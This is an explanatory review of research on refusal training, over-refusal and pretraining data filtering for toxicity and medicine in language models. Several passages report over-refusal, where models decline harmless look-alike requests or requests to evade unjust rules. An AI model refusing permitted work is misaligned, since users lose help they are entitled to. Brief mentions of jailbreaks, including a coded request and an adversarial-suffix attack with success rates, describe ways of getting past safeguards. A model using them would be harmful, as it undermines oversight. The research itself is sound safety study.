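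A second test suggests that the models learned more than a habit of declining. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The helpful-only model took the deontological side on 63% of the statements about duty. After training on harassment examples, the figure rose to 96% with the deontological constitution and fell to 32% with the consequentialist one. The researchers explain this with the persona selection model, a theory that language models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them. If the theory is right, a few hundred answers about harassment could be enough to indicate which character the model should play, and that character would also have views about other harms.

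### Training on written rules

A developer can also teach a model the rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

- OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
- It then gives the model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to those rules.
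- It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the answers, so that the model has to learn the rules themselves.
- Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

In the constitutional method that Del Pinal and colleagues used, the rules shape the training answers, but the model never sees the rules. OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to work out the rules for itself, which takes more data and leads to poorly placed boundaries. It reports that its o1 model, which consults the rules when answering, gives fewer harmful answers and over-refuses less, and that this method generalises strongly to safety situations unlike those in training. In its published example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The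 model decodes the request, consults the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. The rules already cover this harm, so the example doesn't show how the model would respond to a harm that no rule mentions.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that ordinary refusal training often fails on unfamiliar jailbreaks. To test whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, they had each model produce several answers to the same attack and kept the best one. The more answers they drew, the safer the best one was. They concluded that the models had enough safety knowledge but did not use it reliably, because refusal training had taught them superficial shortcuts. Training the models to reason from safety guidelines made them more robust to new attacks.

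The repeated sampling is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. A model that refused an attack one time in five by chance would refuse at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. The improvement after training on guidelines is more convincing, although it too concerns new forms of attack and not new kinds of harm.

Several later methods also train reasoning models for safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model on short, standard refusals can restore its willingness to refuse but may make it much worse at reasoning. SafeChain instead trains on long explanations written by a stronger model, and ThinkSafe trains on the model's own refusals after a guard model has checked them. These methods all use broad categories of harm, so they don't show how much a model could learn from only a few categories. *Safety for Whom?* studies how to make a model refuse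 some requests within a topic while answering the others.

### When refusal spreads too far

Refusal can spread to harmless requests the same way it spreads to harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models in which the rankings by safety and by over-refusal had a correlation of 0.89. Models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones.

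*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. A request for help stealing documents, for instance, may mention an office and a filing cabinet. If the model sees such details only in requests it should refuse, it may learn to treat them as reasons to refuse. After safety training, the models tested refused some requests with the harmful element removed, such as one asking how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. They refused less often as the wording became less similar to the training requests.

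The cannabis and tomato prompts show why examples on both sides of the boundary help. If the training set contains only the cannabis request, with a refusal, the model could learn to refuse requests about illegal drugs, indoor growing or anything hidden, because all three rules fit the example. Adding the tomato request with a helpful answer eliminates the last two, just as the number 6 eliminates candidate rules in Gold's game.

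Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, measured the effect of contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. The refusals covered unsafe requests and others that a chatbot should decline, such as questions too vague to answer. In some versions they added about 1,000 contrast examples. They also tried starting each training answer with a special marker showing whether it was a refusal or a normal reply.

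| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and markers | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With refusals, contrast examples and markers | 99.5% | 13.3% |

The contrast examples cut over-refusal by more than 40% without reducing refusals of unsafe requests, even though there was only one for every ten refusals. The markers reduced over-refusal only when combined with contrast examples. With markers, a developer can also make a model refuse more readily by lowering the probability threshold for starting a refusal. When Jain and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.1, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 99.5% to 100%, but refusals of harmless look-alikes rose from 13% to 23%.

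In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 refusals of questions involving time, such as questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model then refused about 15% of trivia questions, up from almost none, and about 50% of other kinds of request that it should decline, up from about 40%. In percentage points, refusals therefore rose slightly more on questions the model should answer than on those it should refuse. The emergent alignment results measured only the spread to requests that should be refused, so they could have missed a similar rise in unwanted refusals.

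Adding an equal number of answerable questions about time prevented both increases. These contrast examples taught the model a more precise rule, but they also stopped refusal from spreading to other requests that it should decline. To limit over-refusal without losing the useful spread, a developer may need contrast examples for many topics and refusals varied enough to show what the harmful requests have in common.

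Some of these examples require a moral decision as well as careful wording. *Blind Refusal* covers requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Models often refuse these requests because they involve breaking a rule. Developers have to decide which rules a chatbot may help people evade before they can write contrast examples for such cases.

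### What pretraining had already taught

Like the tests of safety classifiers, these experiments did not keep any kind of harm out of pretraining. Del Pinal and colleagues removed chemical and biological requests from the harassment training set, but the helpful-only model had given harmful answers to 97.6% of such requests, so it must already have learned something about the subject. Its pretraining data probably also included statements that poisoning people is wrong.

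The results therefore have two possible explanations. Refusal training may have taught the models a general rule that applies to any harm, including one they had never read about. Alternatively, pretraining may already have taught them which requests a decent assistant would turn down, and refusal training only made them behave like that assistant. The refusals by base models and the persona selection model both favour the second explanation. Both explanations predict that training a model to refuse harassment requests will reduce its harmful answers about poisons if it has read about poisons.

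Explanations of how refusal training spreads make different predictions for a model that saw nothing about a subject in pretraining. If refusal training only brings out associations from pretraining, a model that never read about poisons should refuse a plainly malicious question about one, because the malice is in the wording, but not a neutral question about how to make a poison whose name it doesn't recognize. A fair test would have to leave the subject out of both pretraining and refusal training, which Rathi and Radford's experiment with medicine did not do.

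## Does removing toxic text weaken the recognition of toxicity?

The experiments on refusal training left pretraining unchanged. Researchers have also removed some harms, including toxic language, from pretraining data and then tested whether models recognise them. Toxic language suits such experiments because software can score any text for toxicity. The three main studies all used Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely people are to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion.

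### Less toxic output, weaker detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of two large text collections, C4, which consists of web pages, and the Pile, which also includes books, code and academic papers. For each toxicity filter, they removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

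They measured toxic output by letting each model continue short prompts and scoring the continuations. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from a collection of toxic and harmless text, then testing it on new examples from the same collection. The table gives results for C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output after harmless prompts | Recognition: Social Bias Frames | Recognition: Toxigen | Recognition: DynaHate, round 4 |
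|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter cut toxic output by more than half. It also lowered recognition by 8.6 points on DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech, but by less than 2 points on the other two collections. On the Pile, the same threshold lowered recognition on DynaHate by 2.8 points.

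Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. For a model trained on all of C4, Longpre and colleagues report a score of 91.2 on Social Bias Frames here, but 93.1 in their separate experiments on text quality. Given that 1.9-point gap, a drop of one or two points after filtering means little by itself. But average recognition fell steadily as the filters got stricter, on both C4 and the Pile, and the drop on DynaHate is much larger than 1.9 points.

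The smaller amount of training text is unlikely to explain the filtered models' weaker recognition, because removing the 54% of C4 with the lowest quality scores raised recognition on every test. That quality filter may have left a higher proportion of toxic text, since toxic documents had higher quality scores on average. Books, for example, are well edited but contain a lot of strong language.

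Filtering may reduce general ability mainly because it leaves less text to train on. The strictest toxicity filter lowered scores on ordinary question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that in small models, deleting the toxic sentences, about 3% of the training text, slightly reduced performance, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced it just as much.

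Longpre and colleagues gave every model labelled examples of toxicity before testing how well it recognised toxicity. Their results therefore show that a model learns less from such examples if it was pretrained on little toxic text, not that it cannot recognise toxicity.

### What toxicity filters remove by mistake

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already found a similar trade-off in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their strictest filter removed every C4 document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. When a model generated 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, the probability that at least one was toxic was 87% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 41% for the model trained on filtered text. But filtering also reduced the F1 of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations from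 78 to 73.

The filtered model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 7% higher on the least toxic documents and 34% higher on the most toxic ones.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting some text that wasn't toxic. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention groups who are frequent targets of abuse. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model predicted those about women less well. Filtering worsened predictions more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white Americans' English.

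Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found similar problems when they applied seven filters to web pages. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

Such mistakes might weaken recognition, though neither study tested this. A harmless sentence about gay people can serve as a contrast example, like the harmless look-alikes that reduce over-refusal in refusal training. If a filter deletes it along with the abuse, the model has less opportunity to learn the difference between harmless and abusive text.

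### The entanglement explanation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text to the pretraining data and then suppressing toxic behaviour. (They are not the Li and colleagues who criticised OOD detectors.) Their method resembles Jeff Wu's advice to keep racist text in the data and correct the behaviour in fine-tuning.

They start from the theory that a model represents a feature, such as "this text is toxic", as a direction in the space of its activations. A model has to represent more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as follows:

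entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two features, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

Suppose a model has three features and only two dimensions. If the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two directions are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third feature has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Moving the activations 10 units along the third direction then shifts each of the other features by 1.7 units, compared with 5 in the even arrangement. A feature with low entanglement is therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

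Li and colleagues tested whether rare features become more entangled. They trained tiny models with four dimensions on 12 repeating sequences, four from each of three sources. With 12 features in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. They then varied how much of the data came from one source. When its sequences were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

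By analogy, a language model that has read little toxic text may represent toxicity along much the same direction as a more common, unrelated feature. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities. The toy experiment shows how this could happen, but its 12 arbitrary sequences are very different from toxicity in a real language model.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean web text

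For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on six mixtures of text. Each mixture contained the same amount of C4, plus from 0% to 25% posts from 4chan, in steps of five points. 4chan is an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene messages. They trained the model twice on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance. Even the mixture without 4chan posts probably contained some toxic text, since Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic.

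Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at distinguishing toxic statements from harmless ones in Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). They consider it more important that the model trained on 4chan data had more heads with especially accurate probes, because their method for suppressing toxicity uses only the best heads.

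These results fit the entanglement explanation but don't test it directly. A probe's accuracy measures how well the activations separate toxic from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions of other features.

### Suppressing toxicity at a similar cost

Li and colleagues' main method was steering. While the model wrote, they shifted activations away from the toxic direction in the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. They compared this with prompting the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

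The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each method reduces general ability. A loss of 2.60 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 7.4%. The probability falls to 7.1% at a loss of 2.65, 5.6% at 2.88 and 4.0% at 3.23.

| Training data | Method | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
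|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
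| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, its Toxigen score fell to 16.25, at a loss of 2.65. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss to 2.88 and still left its score at 19.82. After steering, the model trained on toxic data therefore produced less toxic text on these prompts, with a lower loss.

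The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings taken from web pages. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean model (20.09 and 20.41), with a lower loss (2.65 and 2.72). With more steering, the advantage almost disappeared. The 4chan model had a toxicity of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model had 13.33 at 2.88.

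The losses also count against the entanglement explanation. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged that model less, but strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same strength setting may not push both models equally. It does suggest that steering worked better on the 4chan model mainly because each push removed more toxicity, not because it had fewer side effects.

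Without steering, toxicity rose as the proportion of 4chan data increased from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the proportion reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% in general and advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Steering is a research technique, so Li and colleagues also tried two common forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

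| Proportion of 4chan | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text was only about two points less toxic than the one trained on clean data. After DPO, it was 11 points less toxic on Toxigen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. The loss was almost the same for all the DPO models. The benefit peaked at 10% or 15% 4chan text, depending on the test.

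The contrast may arise because DPO uses negative examples and supervised fine-tuning mostly doesn't. The other methods that worked much better on the 4chan model also include information about what to avoid, since steering relies on examples of toxic text and the prompt names toxicity. Perhaps reading toxic text in pretraining helps mainly when later training or instructions refer to it, as with the outlier names given to CLIP. Li and colleagues did not test this idea, and the rejected answers in their DPO data were not chosen specifically for toxicity.

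The researchers also tested resistance to an automated attack that adds a chosen string of characters to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce it with only 200 requests, and strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability.

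### Reasons for caution

The models had about a billion parameters and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. A much larger training set might contain enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept well, even if only a tiny proportion of the documents were toxic. Adding more toxic text would then bring little benefit.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan data were also trained on more text overall. This avoids the problem in the earlier filtering experiments, where the filtered models had less text, but it gives the toxic models an advantage instead. The extra text probably doesn't explain the main result, since it did not improve their loss on ordinary web pages.

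A more serious problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in topics, slang and format as well as toxicity. Steering might have worked well partly because it suppressed the 4chan style as a whole. That can't be the full explanation, because weak steering made the 4chan model far less toxic than the unsteered clean model, so it removed more toxicity than the 4chan posts had added. A better control would add equally informal forum posts that aren't toxic, which could be made by rewriting the 4chan posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) did this with 100,000 pairs of posts from the same collection and greatly reduced their toxicity scores.

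The toxicity scores all come from Perspective API, and Welbl and colleagues had shown that its scores become less reliable after strong detoxification. Human raters judged most of the outputs that it then rated as very likely toxic not to be toxic. Among the outputs scoring above 0.5 from their most heavily filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". If steering or DPO made a model avoid such words, its score could fall without its text becoming much less offensive. Human ratings of Li and colleagues' outputs would help settle whether this happened.

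It will soon be impossible to repeat the experiments exactly, because they used Perspective API, whose last day of service is December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how dependent toxicity research had become on this single proprietary tool.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support parts of the argument, but none is a direct replication. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusals, starting at different points in pretraining. Before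 any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests when it generated text in the standard way.

This result suggests that safe text alone is not enough to make a model safe. It doesn't show that raw toxic text helps, since the other models had also learned from explanations and refusals. Probes separated safe from unsafe text only slightly better in models that started on the rewritten text earlier, unless the training data also tagged harmful passages.

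*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found a contrast between fine-tuning and DPO that resembles Li and colleagues' result. The researchers took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of web text, and another on the same amount of text about harmful scenarios, with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. After identical fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO aimed at helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy but by only 24 in the other.

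The benefit depended on the content, because text about AI values that contained more explicit refusals gave little protection overall. It also came with more refusals of harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues added the harmful scenarios after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the advantage shrank from 9.1 points to 0.5. This is a reason to doubt that Li and colleagues' effect would survive a much larger training run, although their share was far larger, at 10% of the data compared with 1% or less for Lu and colleagues.

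To reduce toxicity during pretraining, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies tokens that contribute to toxic behaviour and suppresses their influence. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in uncensored models and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO. A developer who only wants polite output may therefore not need the model to learn more about toxicity. But a model that produces less toxic text isn't necessarily better at recognising it, as the strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiments showed.

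### A manner of speaking

News reports describe racist attacks, novels contain cruel characters, and dictionaries define insults, so a filtered model can still learn the elements of toxic speech. This may be why filtering never came close to removing a model's ability to recognize toxicity. Even when Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of C4, the classifier built on their model lost only five points of F1.

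O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise knowledge is different. The toxicity experiments can't settle this because they compare models trained on different amounts of text about a harm, rather than models with and without any knowledge of it. They also mostly measure whether a model can identify toxic text or avoid writing it, rather than whether it refuses harmful requests.

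## Can a model refuse questions on a subject it was never taught?

Medicine is a better test of this than toxicity, because much of it consists of facts that a model can't infer from ordinary text. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the pretraining data of a series of language models, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. One kind of filtering made refusal easier to teach, although the toxicity studies had suggested that it would be harder to teach to a model that had read little about the subject.

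### Removing medicine and keeping biology

A developer who removes knowledge of biological weapons would want to keep the rest of biology. Rathi and Radford therefore tried to remove medicine and keep biology, the subject closest to it. They counted symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, psychology, pregnancy, healthcare policy or everyday mentions of the body. This meant the filtered training data could still include a good deal about illness.

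The models learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford compared three ways of filtering the text:

- Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier rates as medical.
- Token loss masking leaves all the text in place but gives the model no training signal for predicting the medical tokens.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

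Suppose a page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch." With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence but doesn't learn to predict "inserted the catheter". With removal, it sees only that the nurse did something and went to lunch.

Filtering by document removes some non-medical text and misses some medical text. The document classifier rated 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so the other half was removed unnecessarily. Only 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% of the pages stayed in the training data with some medical text on them.

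The token filter itself needed many negative examples. To make them, Rathi and Radford used a tool that splits the activations of Gemma 2, a larger language model, into thousands of features. Claude models wrote a short description of each feature and picked out the medical ones, about 600 of which remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. Rathi and Radford then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. Its F1 on new web pages was 89 out of 100.

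### What the filtered models didn't know

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computation it wasted:

compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and 7,000-fold with token removal. Developers often increase training text in proportion to a model's size, so training computation grows with the square of the size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

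The slowdown also grew with model size, but filtering had to start early. When Rathi and Radford used unfiltered text for the first 40% of smaller models' training, filtering became about ten times less effective.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions for medical students, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. The models also answered open questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health queries typed into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering cut the share of factually correct answers by a factor of up to 20, and the shares of relevant and coherent answers by a factor of 3.

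Many of the answers were fluent but absurd. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The model with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one with token removal wrote about cell division until it reached the length limit. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models wrote about temperature, because they had learned "cold" only as the opposite of "hot".

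### Learning to refuse

Rathi and Radford first checked whether the filtered models could still recognise medical text. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes were only slightly less accurate in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one. The gap was clearest in small models with token filtering and closed as the models grew.

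Rathi and Radford then gave refusal training to the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had all already learned to chat. In the training data, HealthSearchQA questions received one-sentence refusals, and requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, received normal answers. The test used new questions from the same two collections, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified each response as a refusal or not. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

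| Pretraining data | Health questions refused | General requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Token loss masking | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | None |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than its share of general requests | Almost as many as health questions |

A model trained with token removal learned the intended rule better than a model that knew medicine. This result counts against Jeff Wu's preference for fine-tuning over filtering.

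No model can refuse more than 100% of questions, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the health questions, even though it had just been trained to refuse them. Evidently the refusal training was too light to make that model refuse reliably. More training might have let it catch up with the filtered model, so the experiment mainly shows how readily each model learned to refuse.

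The failure of document filtering also depended on the form of the refusal. In a second version, the models learned to refuse by outputting a single special marker instead of a sentence. Token removal again led to many more refusals of health questions than no filtering, and loss masking led to about as many as token removal. The model with document filtering now refused only slightly fewer health questions than these two, and it refused few general requests. It could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart, as its probe had suggested, but didn't always use the distinction when it had to write a refusal in words.

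### Telling trained words from untrained ones

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal learned to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not. If so, it could refuse a question about botulism without having learned what botulism is, by detecting that the word is unlike those it had trained on.

This would reconcile their result with the toxicity studies, in which models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it. Toxic language consists mostly of common words, and a model trained on clean text has seen nearly all of them in harmless sentences, so it can't recognise toxicity by unfamiliar words. It has to judge how the words are used, which it has had less training to do.

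The difference between the two kinds of token filtering supports the explanation. The model trained with loss masking also lacked medical knowledge, as its answer about botulism showed. If lack of knowledge alone made refusal easier to learn, this model should have refused more often than the unfiltered one, but it refused slightly less often. Unlike token removal, loss masking left medical words in the input throughout pretraining, and the model used them to predict the words that followed, so they were familiar to it.

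"Untrained" can't be taken entirely literally, however, because the filter classified each token in context. It removed "virus" from an article about measles but kept it in one about computer security. Many medical questions consist largely of words the model had seen in other contexts, such as "cold", "heart" or "cell". The model may have relied on a few rare words, or on new combinations of familiar ones.

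If the explanation is right, the model should be poor at telling one medical subject from another, since both are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to separate papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The token-filtered models were about as good as the others at distinguishing either subject from non-medical text, but much worse at telling the two apart. The document-filtered model, which was still trained on some medical text, did better.

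This test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. In the earlier test, small token-filtered models were also worse at separating medical from non-medical text, but larger ones caught up. The same could happen here, so the result is good evidence for the explanation in small models but weak evidence about large ones.

Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer can't use filtering for fine-grained control over several removed subjects. Suppose a developer filters out virology and wants the chatbot to explain how measles spreads but refuse to explain how to make it spread faster. Both questions contain the same unfamiliar words. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar will refuse both, and training it further to answer the first could make it answer the second too.

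### Refusing out of ignorance

Rathi and Radford consider this good enough for refusal training, because the model only has to refuse when it has no answer. A filtered model would explain the spread of measles badly anyway, so the user loses little when it refuses. Refusing may even help the user by preventing a false answer, such as that botulism comes from social media.

Refusing for lack of knowledge is different from refusing because an answer could cause harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats them as two separate goals and trains models on one after the other. Models trained on safety first refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Those trained on knowledge first learned both kinds of refusal and kept their abilities. A developer who relies on unfamiliarity to prevent harm is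 substituting a lack of knowledge for a judgment about harm, as detectors of unfamiliar requests also do.

The substitution works only while the model lacks the relevant facts, but refusal matters most once a user or a search tool has supplied them. An article pasted into the request would be full of unfamiliar words, which might make the model with token removal more likely to refuse. Or the article might give the model enough context to treat those words as familiar. Rathi and Radford's experiment included no such requests.

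They acknowledge that very capable models might learn a removed subject from a few examples that get past the filter or appear in the request. They argue that filtering would still be useful, because a model that had to work out the missing knowledge would need to write long chains of reasoning about the forbidden subject. A safety classifier could inspect this reasoning, which would give it much more evidence than a short, disguised question.

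### Refusal examples from the removed subject

The refusal training included many medical questions, so the experiment tests whether a model never taught medicine can learn to refuse from negative examples. This is easier than recognising without them that a subject is off limits. Pretraining and refusal training can each include or omit a subject, which gives four cases.

| | Refusal training includes the subject | Refusal training leaves it out |
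|---|---|---|
| Pretraining includes the subject | Ordinary refusal training | Training on harassment, testing on chemical and biological harm |
| Pretraining leaves it out | Rathi and Radford's experiment | Open question |

The trained-against-untrained explanation gives a rough prediction for the open case. Suppose a model that was never taught medicine learns to refuse requests for help with harassment. All the words in its refusal examples will be familiar, so nothing in them will link unfamiliar words to refusal. The model will probably answer a neutral question about botulism with more nonsense about cell division.

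The prediction changes if the refusal examples come from another removed subject. A developer could remove both medicine and astronomy, train the model to refuse questions about astronomy and then ask it about medicine. If it refused, it would have learned to refuse unfamiliar questions in general. This would directly test the explanation. It would also test for a drawback, since the same model might refuse harmless requests that were merely unusual.

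The two collections also differ in style. Questions in HealthSearchQA are mostly short and factual, such as "Can lung cancer be cured?", while Alpaca consists of instructions for all sorts of tasks. A model could do fairly well by refusing anything that looked like a search query. All the models could use this clue, so it can't by itself explain why token removal led to twice as many refusals as no filtering. But a model that understands little of a medical question may rely more on its form. Ruling this out would require testing the models on search-style questions about other subjects, such as how to fix a dripping tap, and on medical requests phrased as instructions.

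Questions about biology would be an even harder test, because they are the permitted questions closest to the medical ones and share some of the removed vocabulary. Alpaca's general requests are mostly far from medicine, so a low refusal rate on them is little evidence of how the model behaves near the boundary a developer would care about.

The health questions were also harmless, so medicine is a clean test of whether a model can refuse a whole subject. But real refusal training would include requests with a visibly bad purpose. Those might help a model that was never taught the subject, because it could learn from the purpose as well as from the unfamiliar words.

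### Larger models and more dangerous subjects

Later studies have extended the filtering part of the experiment, but they measure what models know, not whether they refuse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical filtering with models of up to about a billion parameters. They compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted the correct answers to test questions. In the largest models, document filtering raised the loss on these answers by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, and token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01.

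This confirms that token removal has a much stronger effect on medicine. In both cases, the effect on biology was about a third as large as the effect on medicine, so at these settings token removal was stronger but not more selective. Some permitted biology questions may therefore also be unfamiliar to a filtered model, which would make it harder to confine refusals to medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering a subject out of the training data gives a model no signal about how to behave on that subject. Their method uses some of the removed medical documents as negative examples during pretraining, repeatedly adjusting the model to predict them less well. This is meant to make the knowledge harder to add back later, but it doesn't teach the model to decline medical questions. They caution that their results don't establish how the method would work for truly hazardous knowledge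 or in larger models.

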